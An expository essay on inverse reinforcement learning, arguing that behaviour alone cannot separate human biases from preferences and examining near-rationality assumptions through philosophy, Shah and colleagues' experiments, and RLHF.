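# Hidden normative assumptions in schemes that learn human biases from data

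## Why behaviour alone cannot show what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a numerical value to each state or action, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In the inverse problem, the researcher has the behaviour and wants the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal. They intended it for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what reward a natural system pursues.

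Economists had been doing much the same thing since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and the two traditions now share most of their mathematics. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

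How accurate a reward function needs to be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a wrong reward function is acceptable if the goal is only to imitate an expert and the machine behaves well, but not if the goal is to learn a person's preferences in order to serve them.

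What a person does depends on both what they want and how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the process that turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is the full rule for what the person does in each situation. The planner accounts for all of the person's good sense and foolishness. A planner-reward pair is one way of dividing a policy into what the person wants and how they pursue it. In these terms, a person has a bias when their behaviour systematically departs from what would best serve their reward function.

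An observer sees only the policy, so most methods get at the reward function by assuming a planner. Ng and Russell assumed a perfect one. The commonest choice since then is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(action) ∝ exp(b × Q(action))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect if they take the action and then act optimally, and b measures how rational they are. They choose at random when b is zero and almost always take the best option when b is large. This model treats errors as random, but human errors are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people recognise this as the planning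 fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work will take. But a method that assumes random error cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to get a better planner. Researchers can build knowledge of human psychology into the model by hand, or they can learn the model from data. Joint bias learning takes the second approach, estimating the planner, including its biases, together with the reward function. This is appealing because nobody has a complete list of human biases, and guessing the wrong one does damage. Shah and colleagues observe that a system that attributes the student's conduct to a weakness for short-term pleasure may infer that the student enjoys long nights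 of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. They tested experimentally whether biases can be learned from data instead, but the approach has a logical problem that exists regardless of any experiment.

### One habit, three people

Suppose someone watches television on 80% of evenings and exercises on the rest. With two options the Boltzmann formula reduces to

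P(TV) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bD))

where D is the value of television minus the value of exercise. Setting the left side to 0.8 gives exp(−bD) = 0.25, so bD = ln 4 = 1.39. That is everything the record yields. It fixes the product and leaves the factors free. With b = 2 the person prefers television by 0.69. With b = 0.1 they prefer it by 13.9, and are a passionate viewer who chooses very erratically. Nothing in the formula requires b to be positive, either.

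| Who the person might be | How they choose | Value of TV minus exercise | Chance of TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a mild taste for television | b = 1: the better option more often | +1.39 | 80% |
| A contrary person who wants exercise | b = −1: the worse option more often | −1.39 | 80% |
| A present-biased person who wants exercise | b = 1, with later payoffs multiplied by 0.371 | −0.5 | 80% |

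In the present-biased case, television has a value of 0. Exercise has a value of −2.5 now and 3 later, for a total of 0.5, so the person would be better off exercising. But at the moment of choice, the person discounts the later benefit to 0.371 × 3 = 1.11. Exercise then seems to have a total value of −1.39, and the person chooses television four evenings in five.

All three people behave identically, but a helpful assistant should find the television lover a good series and get the other two out of the house. Observing a thousand evenings would pin the 80% down to within two or three percentage points, but it would not help choose between the rows of the table. Nobody seriously believes in the contrary person, but the reason for ruling them out isn't in the record of behaviour.

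The present-biased row also rests on a hidden judgement that the 0.371 is a defect in how the person decides. One could equally say that they care less about later benefits. The multiplier then belongs in the reward function, exercise is worth −1.39 to them, and the present-biased person becomes the television lover. Skalse and Abate work through a similar case, in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, the benefits are worth 30, and a reward t steps ahead is divided by 1 + t. At home, the person values the plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they buy the membership. At the gym door, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate note that the ordinary notion of optimality does not determine which of these evaluations a "best" policy should satisfy, and they define three rival notions: keeping to the plan made at the start, replanning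 at every step without foreseeing one's own change of mind, or foreseeing it and never buying the membership.

Even the meaning of the 20% of evenings spent exercising is open to dispute. Rawat and Rust show that economists and computer scientists arrive at almost the same formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' version, the person chooses optimally every evening, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them, such as how tired the person is. In an early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, the same variation counts as error. So two researchers can agree on the formula and the data and still disagree about whether the person made any mistakes.

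### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The television example has a general form, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove it under conditions very generous to the observer. They suppose that the observer already knows the environment perfectly and knows the person's entire policy, so that further watching has nothing to add. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy. Then comes their Theorem 1:

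For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function goes in. Perhaps the person on the sofa wants above all to be a concert pianist. A planner that turns every possible desire into four evenings of television and one of exercise makes this fit perfectly. The other half of the theorem runs the opposite way: any planner that can produce the policy at all produces it for some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function whatever, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could never have led to the behaviour. (The formal setting has deterministic policies, but the authors point out that it also accommodates pseudo-random ones, and so an 80/20 habit, because a state can carry the whole history.)

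Among the compatible pairs are some that reproduce the behaviour exactly and carry no sensible information about what the person wants. These are degenerate pairs, and Armstrong and Mindermann single out three:

- **An indifferent planner with a zero reward function.** The person wants nothing, and their planner outputs their actual behaviour regardless.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does.** The reward function pays 1 for the action the person in fact takes in each situation and 0 for every other. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so the person is perfectly rational and has never made a mistake.
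- **An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward.** The reward function pays −1 for the action the person takes and 0 for the rest, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward. The person gets everything wrong, always.

An assistant that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything. If it accepted the greedy pair, it would try to keep the person's behaviour exactly as it is, including the missed deadlines. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop them doing anything they now do. The contrary television viewer also comes from double negation. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged. This works for every compatible pair, including the sensible ones.

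Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee complained that the paper made strong claims without human subjects, and added that researchers already knew their methods might miss the true reward but still got good enough performance. I don't think a theorem about what any behavioural data could establish needs human subjects. The objection about performance is better, but it holds only for imitation. A machine that had learned the greedy degenerate pair could imitate the television viewer perfectly and still have no information about whether they would like help getting to the gym.

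### How costly the ignorance could be

Perhaps an assistant could stay ignorant of the reward function and still do reasonably well by hedging. The measure for this is regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one, as judged by a given reward function:

Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of π under R)

Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that see a possibly corrupted version of the true reward. An unknown planner plays the part of the unknown corruption, since it too distorts the reward before the observer gets any sign of it. The bound is that for any policy π the assistant might follow,

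max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the assistant follows, at least one reward function fits all its observations and makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst policy could be under any reward function.

Everitt and colleagues let rewards run from 0 to 1 and pair each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same thing. The agent therefore acts the same in both worlds. If it earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror. Let M and m be the best and worst possible totals in the original. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m, the most regret any policy could have in either world, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m.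 Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the bound.

An assistant might have to plan 100 evenings of television or exercise for the television viewer without knowing whether television is worth 1 an evening and exercise 0, or the reverse. Planning k evenings of television loses 100 − k if television is the valuable activity, and k if exercise is. An even split loses 50 either way, and any other split risks losing more, up to 100 if every evening goes to the wrong activity.

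This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that a real assistant would usually do half as badly as possible. An assistant with good reason to think one reward function likelier than its opposite can expect to do much better, but by Theorem 1 that reason must come from something other than behaviour. Another NeurIPS referee argued, fairly it seems, that the bound repeated Everitt and colleagues' theorem and that the paper's real novelty was its proof about simplicity. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both papers for the point that behaviour does not determine reward unless one assumes the right link between them.

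### Why watching in more places does not settle it

Researchers had long known that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous, but the ambiguity they knew about was milder, and they had found ways to reduce it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two kinds. Representational ambiguity is harmless because it covers only differences that change no decision in any environment, such as doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each. Experimental ambiguity arises because a single environment may not give the agent the choices that would distinguish one possible reward function from another.

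Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid of squares that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then it values y, and the distances give some idea of how much. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can recover the reward function to any precision, apart from its units, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is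 indifferent.

A reward function is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would recover it in principle. Expert behaviour in a single environment identifies the reward function only up to what *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes as a state-dependent potential. This means that each state can be given a bonus on arrival that is taken back, suitably discounted, on departure, without changing the behaviour. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to identify the reward function up to an additive constant.

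All these results depend on knowing the planner. Amin and Singh's agent is optimal, so its choices reliably show what it values. Without that assumption, adding environments no longer reveals the agent's values. Suppose an experimenter offers the television viewer a cash bonus that adds 1 to the value of exercise. For the person with a mild taste for television, D falls from 1.39 to 0.39 and television drops to 60% of evenings. For the contrary person, D falls from −1.39 to −2.39 and television rises to 92%. Observing a drop to 60% therefore rules out the contrary person only if the experimenter already knows that people like being paid. If the contrary person dislikes money, the bonus instead subtracts 1 from the value of exercise, their D becomes −0.39, and they too watch television on 60% of evenings.

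Similarly, for any number of environments, a planner that returns the observed behaviour in each one is compatible with every reward function. Even an observer who knows exactly how a person is biased sometimes cannot recover enough about what the person wants. Skalse and Abate prove that if someone discounts the future hyperbolically, as in the gym example, then in nearly every environment their behaviour is consistent with reward functions that imply different best policies for an ordinary, exponentially discounting agent.

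Armstrong's blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to a rival theory of gravity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could change the relative probability of the two theories, because they predict the same things. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions, but it matters a great deal for preferences, because a machine will act on the reward function as well as predict with it. A commenter on the post gives two examples of how widely those actions could differ. An AI might decide that a coffee drinker would rather not depend on coffee, and that drinking it is a mistake. It might also decide that people who have never tried heroin want it, because they would seek it out once they had tried it, and that abstaining is the mistake. Each theory of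 what people want can match their present behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a suitable account of human error.

### Where the judgement enters

Something other than behaviour has to choose among the compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption: an assumption about which rewards are plausible, or about what counts as reasonable conduct, that observed behaviour cannot establish. They present their result as an instance of the gap David Hume described between "is" and "ought", the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some further premise. In their version the "is" is the person's behaviour and the "ought" is the reward function. They also put the point in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy π, one has to average over planners:

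P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without P(p), a view about which planners are likely, the left side has no value at all.

I think the comparison with Hume holds in a narrower form, even if what a person wants is a fact about them, an "is" like any other. These methods use the reward function to describe a person's psychology, but also as the standard for which of their choices count as mistakes and what a machine should bring about on their behalf. Choosing that standard is the part that resembles an "ought".

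People constantly make such judgements about each other, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share normative assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. A method for learning biases also needs normative assumptions, which enter in four main places.

A designer can make the near-rationality assumption, that people act close to optimally for what they want. This rules out the explanation that the television viewer is contrary and does the opposite of what they want, and it favours the explanation that they have a mild taste for television. The designer can also use a simplicity prior, which gives shorter explanations higher probability before any data come in, although Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity by itself does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Another option is to restrict the method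 to a bias family, a fixed list of possible biases with adjustable parameters. If the list includes present bias but not contrariness, it already reflects the designer's judgement about which explanations to allow. Finally, the designer can ask the person and rely on their endorsement, their own reflective verdict on whether a choice was right or a mistake. The viewer may well say that they wish they had gone to the gym, but this statement is also behaviour, and a planner can be found that explains it away, so the designer still needs a reason to believe them.

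## The case for assuming people are close to rational

The near-rationality assumption rules out the contrary television viewer, because someone who does the opposite of what they want on four evenings in five is far from optimal. One could defend the assumption as a rough generalisation, since most people feed themselves and turn up for work. Several philosophers go further and argue that nobody could attribute wants to another person at all without first assuming that most of what that person does is sensible. If they are right, the assumption is part of the idea of wanting something, and a designer who makes it is not adding an assumption of their own.

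### Why wants need a background of good sense

Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), compares beliefs and desires to lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. Someone who seemed to find three rods that broke this rule could blame the measuring procedure or conclude that the rods were not rigid, but if they gave up the rule, they would have no concept of length to apply. Davidson thinks that we likewise cannot apply the concepts of belief and desire to people without assuming they are largely rational. An observer cannot assign beliefs and desires one at a time, because each makes sense only alongside others. Reaching for an umbrella, for example, is a sign that someone expects rain only if they also want to stay dry. Even to be wrong about the time of a train, a person must be right about a good deal else,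 such as what trains are and where this one goes. So an observer has to assume that people are largely consistent before attributing any error to them, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

In Davidson's best-known illustration, a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position.) Either your friend has misjudged the boat or they use the word "yawl" differently from you. If their eyesight is good and the view is clear, the second explanation is more plausible. Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) describes a person's acceptance of a sentence as "the vector of two forces", what they believe and what their words mean. An interpreter sees only the result and can work out both only by supposing that most of what people say is true. Someone observing the television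 viewer has the same problem, because they see only a habit that results from both what the viewer values and how the viewer chooses.

An even closer precursor of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is the one set by Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his brain and how he would respond in circumstances that never arise. He then asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis proposes six constraints, two of which bear on mistakes:

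- **The Rationalization Principle.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his actual behaviour should have the highest expected utility of the options open to him, meaning the highest value to him when he weights each outcome by how likely he thinks it is.
- **The Principle of Charity.** Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by the interpreter's own lights, with allowances for his different life. In Lewis's refined version, Karl and the interpreter share roughly the same way of learning from evidence and roughly the same basic values. Karl may still like raw eel if he grew up eating it.

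Rationalization constrains the planner and Charity constrains the reward function, and both are needed to remove the degenerate pairs. Rationalization removes the indifferent planner, which gives Karl no reasons for anything, and the anti-greedy one, which gives him reasons to do the opposite. It leaves the greedy pair, in which Karl wants exactly to make the movements he makes and is perfectly rational in making them. Charity removes that pair, because nobody has basic values like that. A near-rationality assumption that places no limits on what people may want is therefore weaker than it seems. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* similarly objects that, on one reading of Lewis's method, anything Karl does will trivially confirm both principles. The objection is fair if the interpreter may invent a new desire for every movement. Lewis can answer that the desires must come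 from values the interpreter shares, but then much of the constraint comes from those values rather than from the assumption of rationality.

Lewis is open about this. He imagines someone protesting that the standard for what Karl ought to want is only the interpreter's opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He also answers the suggestion that the assumption goes beyond the evidence. He thinks the common-sense principles connecting belief, desire and action are partly definitions of those words and partly an empirical claim that human beings have states that fit the definitions. On this account, the contrary viewer is hardly a rival hypothesis that the data have failed to exclude, because a quantity that a person's planner reliably works against is not what anyone means by a want, even if it is called a reward function.

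In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turns charity into a procedure, which he calls the intentional stance. To predict what something will do, you treat it as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to desire. For people, the list of desires begins with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and any bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation. You then predict that it will act to get what it desires in the light of what it believes. You begin by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. Dennett defends this procedure on the grounds that it works with people almost all the time. For example, almost anyone can explain why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college award whatever degrees it liked, because they can work out how people would respond to the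 new incentives without knowing anything about the individuals involved.

### How much error, and where

This shows that people cannot be wrong about everything, but an assistant needs to know what a particular person is wrong about. Suppose an observer knows ten habits of the television viewer, and each habit either serves what the viewer wants or is a mistake. There are 1,024 ways to sort the habits. If charity means assuming at most two mistakes, 56 ways remain: one with no mistakes, ten with one and 45 with two. This excludes the interpretation in which the viewer gets everything wrong. But the television is a mistake in some of the remaining interpretations, the early nights or the skipped breakfasts are mistakes in others, and in one the viewer makes no mistakes.

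An interpreter who maximised charity would always choose the interpretation in which the person makes no mistakes, and so would never find a bias. A method for learning biases has to be less charitable than that, but the principle of charity does not determine how much less. Dennett's list of basic desires does not settle the television example either, since comfort and entertainment favour the sofa while survival favours the gym. Dennett sets irrationality aside as a "knotty" problem of interpretation. Davidson concedes that any theory of a real person will be a compromise, and that there may be no objective grounds for choosing between the compromises.

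In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates how people choose between explanations of behavior. A boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. The boy could be perfectly rational, since perhaps he believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or perhaps he wants to cheat. Stich's first assumption is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, and surely most customers would agree. They blame his arithmetic because they know what children are like, whereas a general presumption of rationality would have led them to a different explanation.

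Stich also argues that people do not measure one another against ideal rationality. He describes two employees who fail to prevent an accident. Oscar, a safety engineer, has data that logically entail a warning sign, but the theorem needed to see this is proved only six months later. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He sees the light and remembers the instruction, but says it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Measured against a perfect reasoner, both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they already believed. Yet Oscar's failure is understandable, because anyone can imagine being him, while Otto's is so strange that people start to look for a hidden motive. If Stich is right, distance from the optimal policy is a poor stand-in for the charity people extend to each other, because they find some large departures from the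 optimum ordinary and some small ones baffling.

A defender of near-rationality might argue that evolution tends to eliminate creatures with false beliefs and foolish habits. Stich replies that natural selection favours whatever helps an organism survive, and false beliefs sometimes do. An animal with plenty of food to choose from may do best to conclude from one bout of sickness that everything resembling its last meal is poisonous. In a separate paper, Stich (1985) rejects the philosophical arguments that experiments could never demonstrate human irrationality. The principle of charity can survive both points, because it requires only that people be sensible on the whole. But it therefore allows many systematic faults in particular areas, and it gives no reason to expect those faults to be small where a machine most needs to detect them.

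### Turning the assumption into an algorithm

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much assuming near-rationality helps in learning biases and rewards together. They accept that no amount of data would separate the two without some assumption, and they ask how little they can assume. They state three assumptions about their planner, which takes a description of the environment and a reward function as input.

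**Assumption 1** is that the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, which lets a method pool evidence across tasks. Rohin Shah said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that he could not define this formally, since a planner that contains a separate instruction for every environment is technically still one planner. In the code, the assumption amounts to using a single neural network for all the tasks and relying on the tendency of such networks to find simple patterns. The assumption does not rule out double negation, since a planner that minimises reward can do so consistently in every environment.

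Assumption 2a, the near-rationality assumption, is that the person is close to optimal. Shah and colleagues describe it as a weaker version of Boltzmann rationality.

**Assumption 2b**, an alternative to 2a, is that the researcher already knows the person's reward function on some of the tasks, for instance because the researcher paid them in lottery tickets. The researcher can use those tasks to learn how the person pursues what they want, then apply that knowledge to tasks where the reward function is unknown.

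Shah and colleagues needed a planner that they could learn from data by adjusting it in small steps, so they used a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard way to find an optimal policy. It gives each location a value equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best location reachable from it, and repeats the calculation until the values spread outwards from the rewards. The network has the same structure, with ten rounds of updating, but adjustable weights replace the fixed rules. Depending on its weights, it can plan almost optimally, plan short-sightedly or misjudge risks.

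The network is also differentiable, so researchers can calculate how a slight change in any weight or reward would alter the resulting policy. They can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network reproduces a person's behaviour, which trains it to plan as the person does. Or they can hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards to estimate what the person wants. They can also adjust both together, but then the theorem becomes a concern, because countless combinations of weights and rewards will fit the behaviour.

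Algorithm 1 relies on Assumption 2b. It trains the planner on the tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and then infers the rewards on the remaining tasks. Algorithm 2 relies on Assumption 2a and has four steps:

1. Generate random environments and reward functions, and calculate the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the network to reproduce those policies, so that it starts out as an approximately optimal planner.
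3. Hold this planner fixed and infer a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards.
4. Starting from there, adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

The first two steps take place before the algorithm has seen any of the demonstrator's behaviour, and they give it a near-rational planner as a starting point. Training then moves the planner away from optimality only as far as it must to fit the behaviour. The hope is that this will stop well short of a planner that pursues the opposite of every goal it is given. This follows Dennett's advice to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards, with gradient descent making the revisions.

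Filan pointed out that how far the planner can drift from the optimal weights depends on how long the training runs and how large its steps are. He suggested explicitly penalising the network for moving away from those weights. Shah agreed that this seemed better and easier to control, and said he had used a starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work. Ordinary engineering settings therefore determined how irrational a person could be assumed to be, without anyone having to state this as a judgement about people.

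### What the optimal start contributed

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and each move had some chance of sending the demonstrator sideways. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 of them, which came with the rewards attached, and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received no rewards with its demonstrations, but it was also given 7,000 simulated optimal policies to start from. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

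One of the demonstrators was optimal and five had biases. Two of the biased ones discounted the future hyperbolically. The naive one set off for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and avoided it by taking a longer, more dangerous route. A myopic demonstrator could not see distant rewards. An overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping into a penalty, and an underconfident one made long detours around penalties it would probably never have hit. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula.

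The score is the true reward that an optimal planner collects when it pursues the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and then froze its weights, so this version used an assumed planner instead of a learned one. The last column below gives their averages over all twelve demonstrators. The other two columns are averages of their published figures for the demonstrators without noise and with noise, respectively.

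| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learn both together from an optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

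The bottom two rows are the best evidence for the near-rationality assumption. With the same network, demonstrations and training objective, removing the optimal start reduced the score from 86.4% to 2.6%. Shah told Filan that pursuing a random reward function should score roughly zero, because the true rewards were about as likely to be negative as positive. The score was 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards did not depend on the demonstrator. Alternating between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards, instead of adjusting both at once, produced a similar drop, from 85.0% with the optimal start to −3.9% without it.

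The table gives less support for learning biases. Algorithm 2 beats the assumption of optimality by 19 points overall, but by less than half a point among demonstrators without noise, even though five of those six had a systematic bias. Among the noisy demonstrators, it beats the Boltzmann assumption by one point. The algorithm seems to have learned mostly whether the demonstrator was noisy, which allowed it to match whichever standard assumption suited the case. Shah and colleagues report that the learning methods tend to perform on par with the better of the two assumptions.

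Starting from near-rationality may even have held Algorithm 2 back with the demonstrators whose biases a useful assistant would most need to understand. It recovered much less of what they valued than Algorithm 1, which was trained on demonstrations with known rewards and so did not need to start from that assumption. For the noisy naive demonstrator, Algorithm 2 scored 75.8%, no better than the 77.3% from simply assuming Boltzmann rationality, while Algorithm 1 scored 98.5%. For the noisy sophisticated demonstrator, Algorithm 2 scored 77.0%, the Boltzmann assumption 74.5% and Algorithm 1 98.8%.

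Shah and colleagues draw a different moral, which is that the neural network is too crude a planner. To measure what it cost them, they replaced it with an exact calculation that assumes an optimal person. On the optimal demonstrator this scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2, and they conclude that the loss from approximate planning dwarfs the benefit of learning biases. (The 86.2% in their text matches the results for the alternating version. Algorithm 2 as they define it, with joint training, scored 88.5% on the same demonstrator.)

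That comparison favours the exact planner, since its assumption of perfect rationality is true of the optimal demonstrator. The assumption was false for the five biased demonstrators without noise, yet the planner still scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on them. It coped less well with random mistakes than with these consistent ones, and its score fell to 8.7% on the noisy versions of both the optimal and overconfident demonstrators. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below that of either learning algorithm.

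Part of the reason may be that the task is forgiving. Shah and colleagues explain that a method can score well by identifying the best square in the grid, going there and staying put, and that a biased demonstrator reveals that square if it eventually reaches it. The overconfident demonstrator takes foolish risks along the way, but it usually wants what it walks towards. The present-biased television viewer stays in on four evenings out of five, so an observer who judged by where they usually ended up would identify the sofa as the best place.

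### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

Researchers normally judge a model of behaviour by how well it predicts new behaviour, which Shah and colleagues also measured. They kept the rewards the same, moved the walls, and used each learned planner and reward function to predict the demonstrator's actions. For the optimal demonstrator, joint training predicted 63.6% of actions correctly with the optimal start and 72.4% without it.

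So for all twelve demonstrators, the version that had learned nothing about what the demonstrator wanted was better at predicting what it did. A researcher who chose between the two versions by their accuracy on new grids would have picked the one that scored 2.6%. By contrast, the exact planner inferred rewards that earned 98.1% of the maximum for the optimal demonstrator, but it predicted only 25.7% of that demonstrator's actions, when guessing among the five possible actions would have got 20%.

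The accuracy figures alone are limited evidence because several actions are often equally good. A demonstrator may be able to reach a square by going up and then right or right and then up, and a planner that expects one route gets no credit when the demonstrator takes the other. This helps explain why no method came close to 100%, and why a planner with excellent rewards could score so badly. It does not obviously explain the gap between the two trained networks, which faced the same ties. The network that did not have to resemble a sensible planner could use its weights and its "rewards" together to imitate behaviour. This is an example of the theorem's result occurring in a real learning algorithm, without anyone trying to construct a degenerate pair.

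Shah has since become more sympathetic to the simple assumption. Filan suggested to him that, if people are biased in so many strange ways, it might be more honest to admit ignorance and use a Boltzmann model. Shah mostly agreed. He said a model needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and a Boltzmann model is a natural way to do both. But he disagreed that it assumes nothing, because the model that assumes least has people act at random, and their actions would then reveal nothing about rewards.

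He also described how a Boltzmann model handles a systematic mistake. It treats each choice as the toss of a weighted coin, so a person who always errs in the same direction must have had an extraordinary run of tails. Two hypotheses about the television viewer, both with b = 1, are that they prefer television by 1.39 and that they prefer exercise by 1.39. The first gives an 80% chance of television on any evening and the second gives 20%. Eight evenings of television out of ten favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 4 to the power of 6, or about 4,000. Filan concluded, and Shah agreed, that the model will infer that the person wanted what they did. If the viewer is present-biased, more observation will only raise the probability the model assigns to the wrong hypothesis.

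### The same assumption in language models

Developers of language models make the near-rationality assumption every time they train on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward function R to their choices. They then train the model to produce answers that R rates highly. The standard formula for the comparisons is

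P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the television formula with b set to 1. The size of b only sets the units of reward here, but its positive sign reflects a normative assumption that raters usually choose the answer they value more. Suppose that raters pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 80% of the time. The fitted reward for confidence is then ln 4, or about 1.39, whether the raters value confidence or are misled by it. Hiring more raters would make this estimate more precise, but it would not help the developers determine which explanation is correct.

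*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that such noisily rational models fit people badly. It lists systematic departures from them, including loss aversion, sensitivity to how a question is framed, and misjudged probabilities. It adds that many everyday decisions are too complex for anyone to solve optimally, so people have to rely on rules of thumb. It presents resource rationality, the view that people make good use of their limited time and mental effort, as a promising alternative. This standard allows for mistakes and gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. It would put the television viewer's Sunday plan to exercise ahead of Tuesday's decision to stay in. That ranking seems sensible, but it is also a value judgement that favours the reflective self over the tired one. Resource rationality still assumes that people are close to rational, but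 by a more achievable standard.

A trained model also has its own expectations about how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested these using 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, each answered by at least 15 people. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what people would choose, and compared the predictions with a rule of always taking the gamble with the highest expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48. Stronger models were generally further from human behaviour in this respect. The correlation was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, and 0.80 for the larger Llama-3 model. GPT-4o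 came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models did not consistently predict rational choices. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with the expected-value rule, and its answers looked like a mixture of weighing the probabilities properly and ignoring them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' picture of people may come partly from their training data, because editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles before publication.

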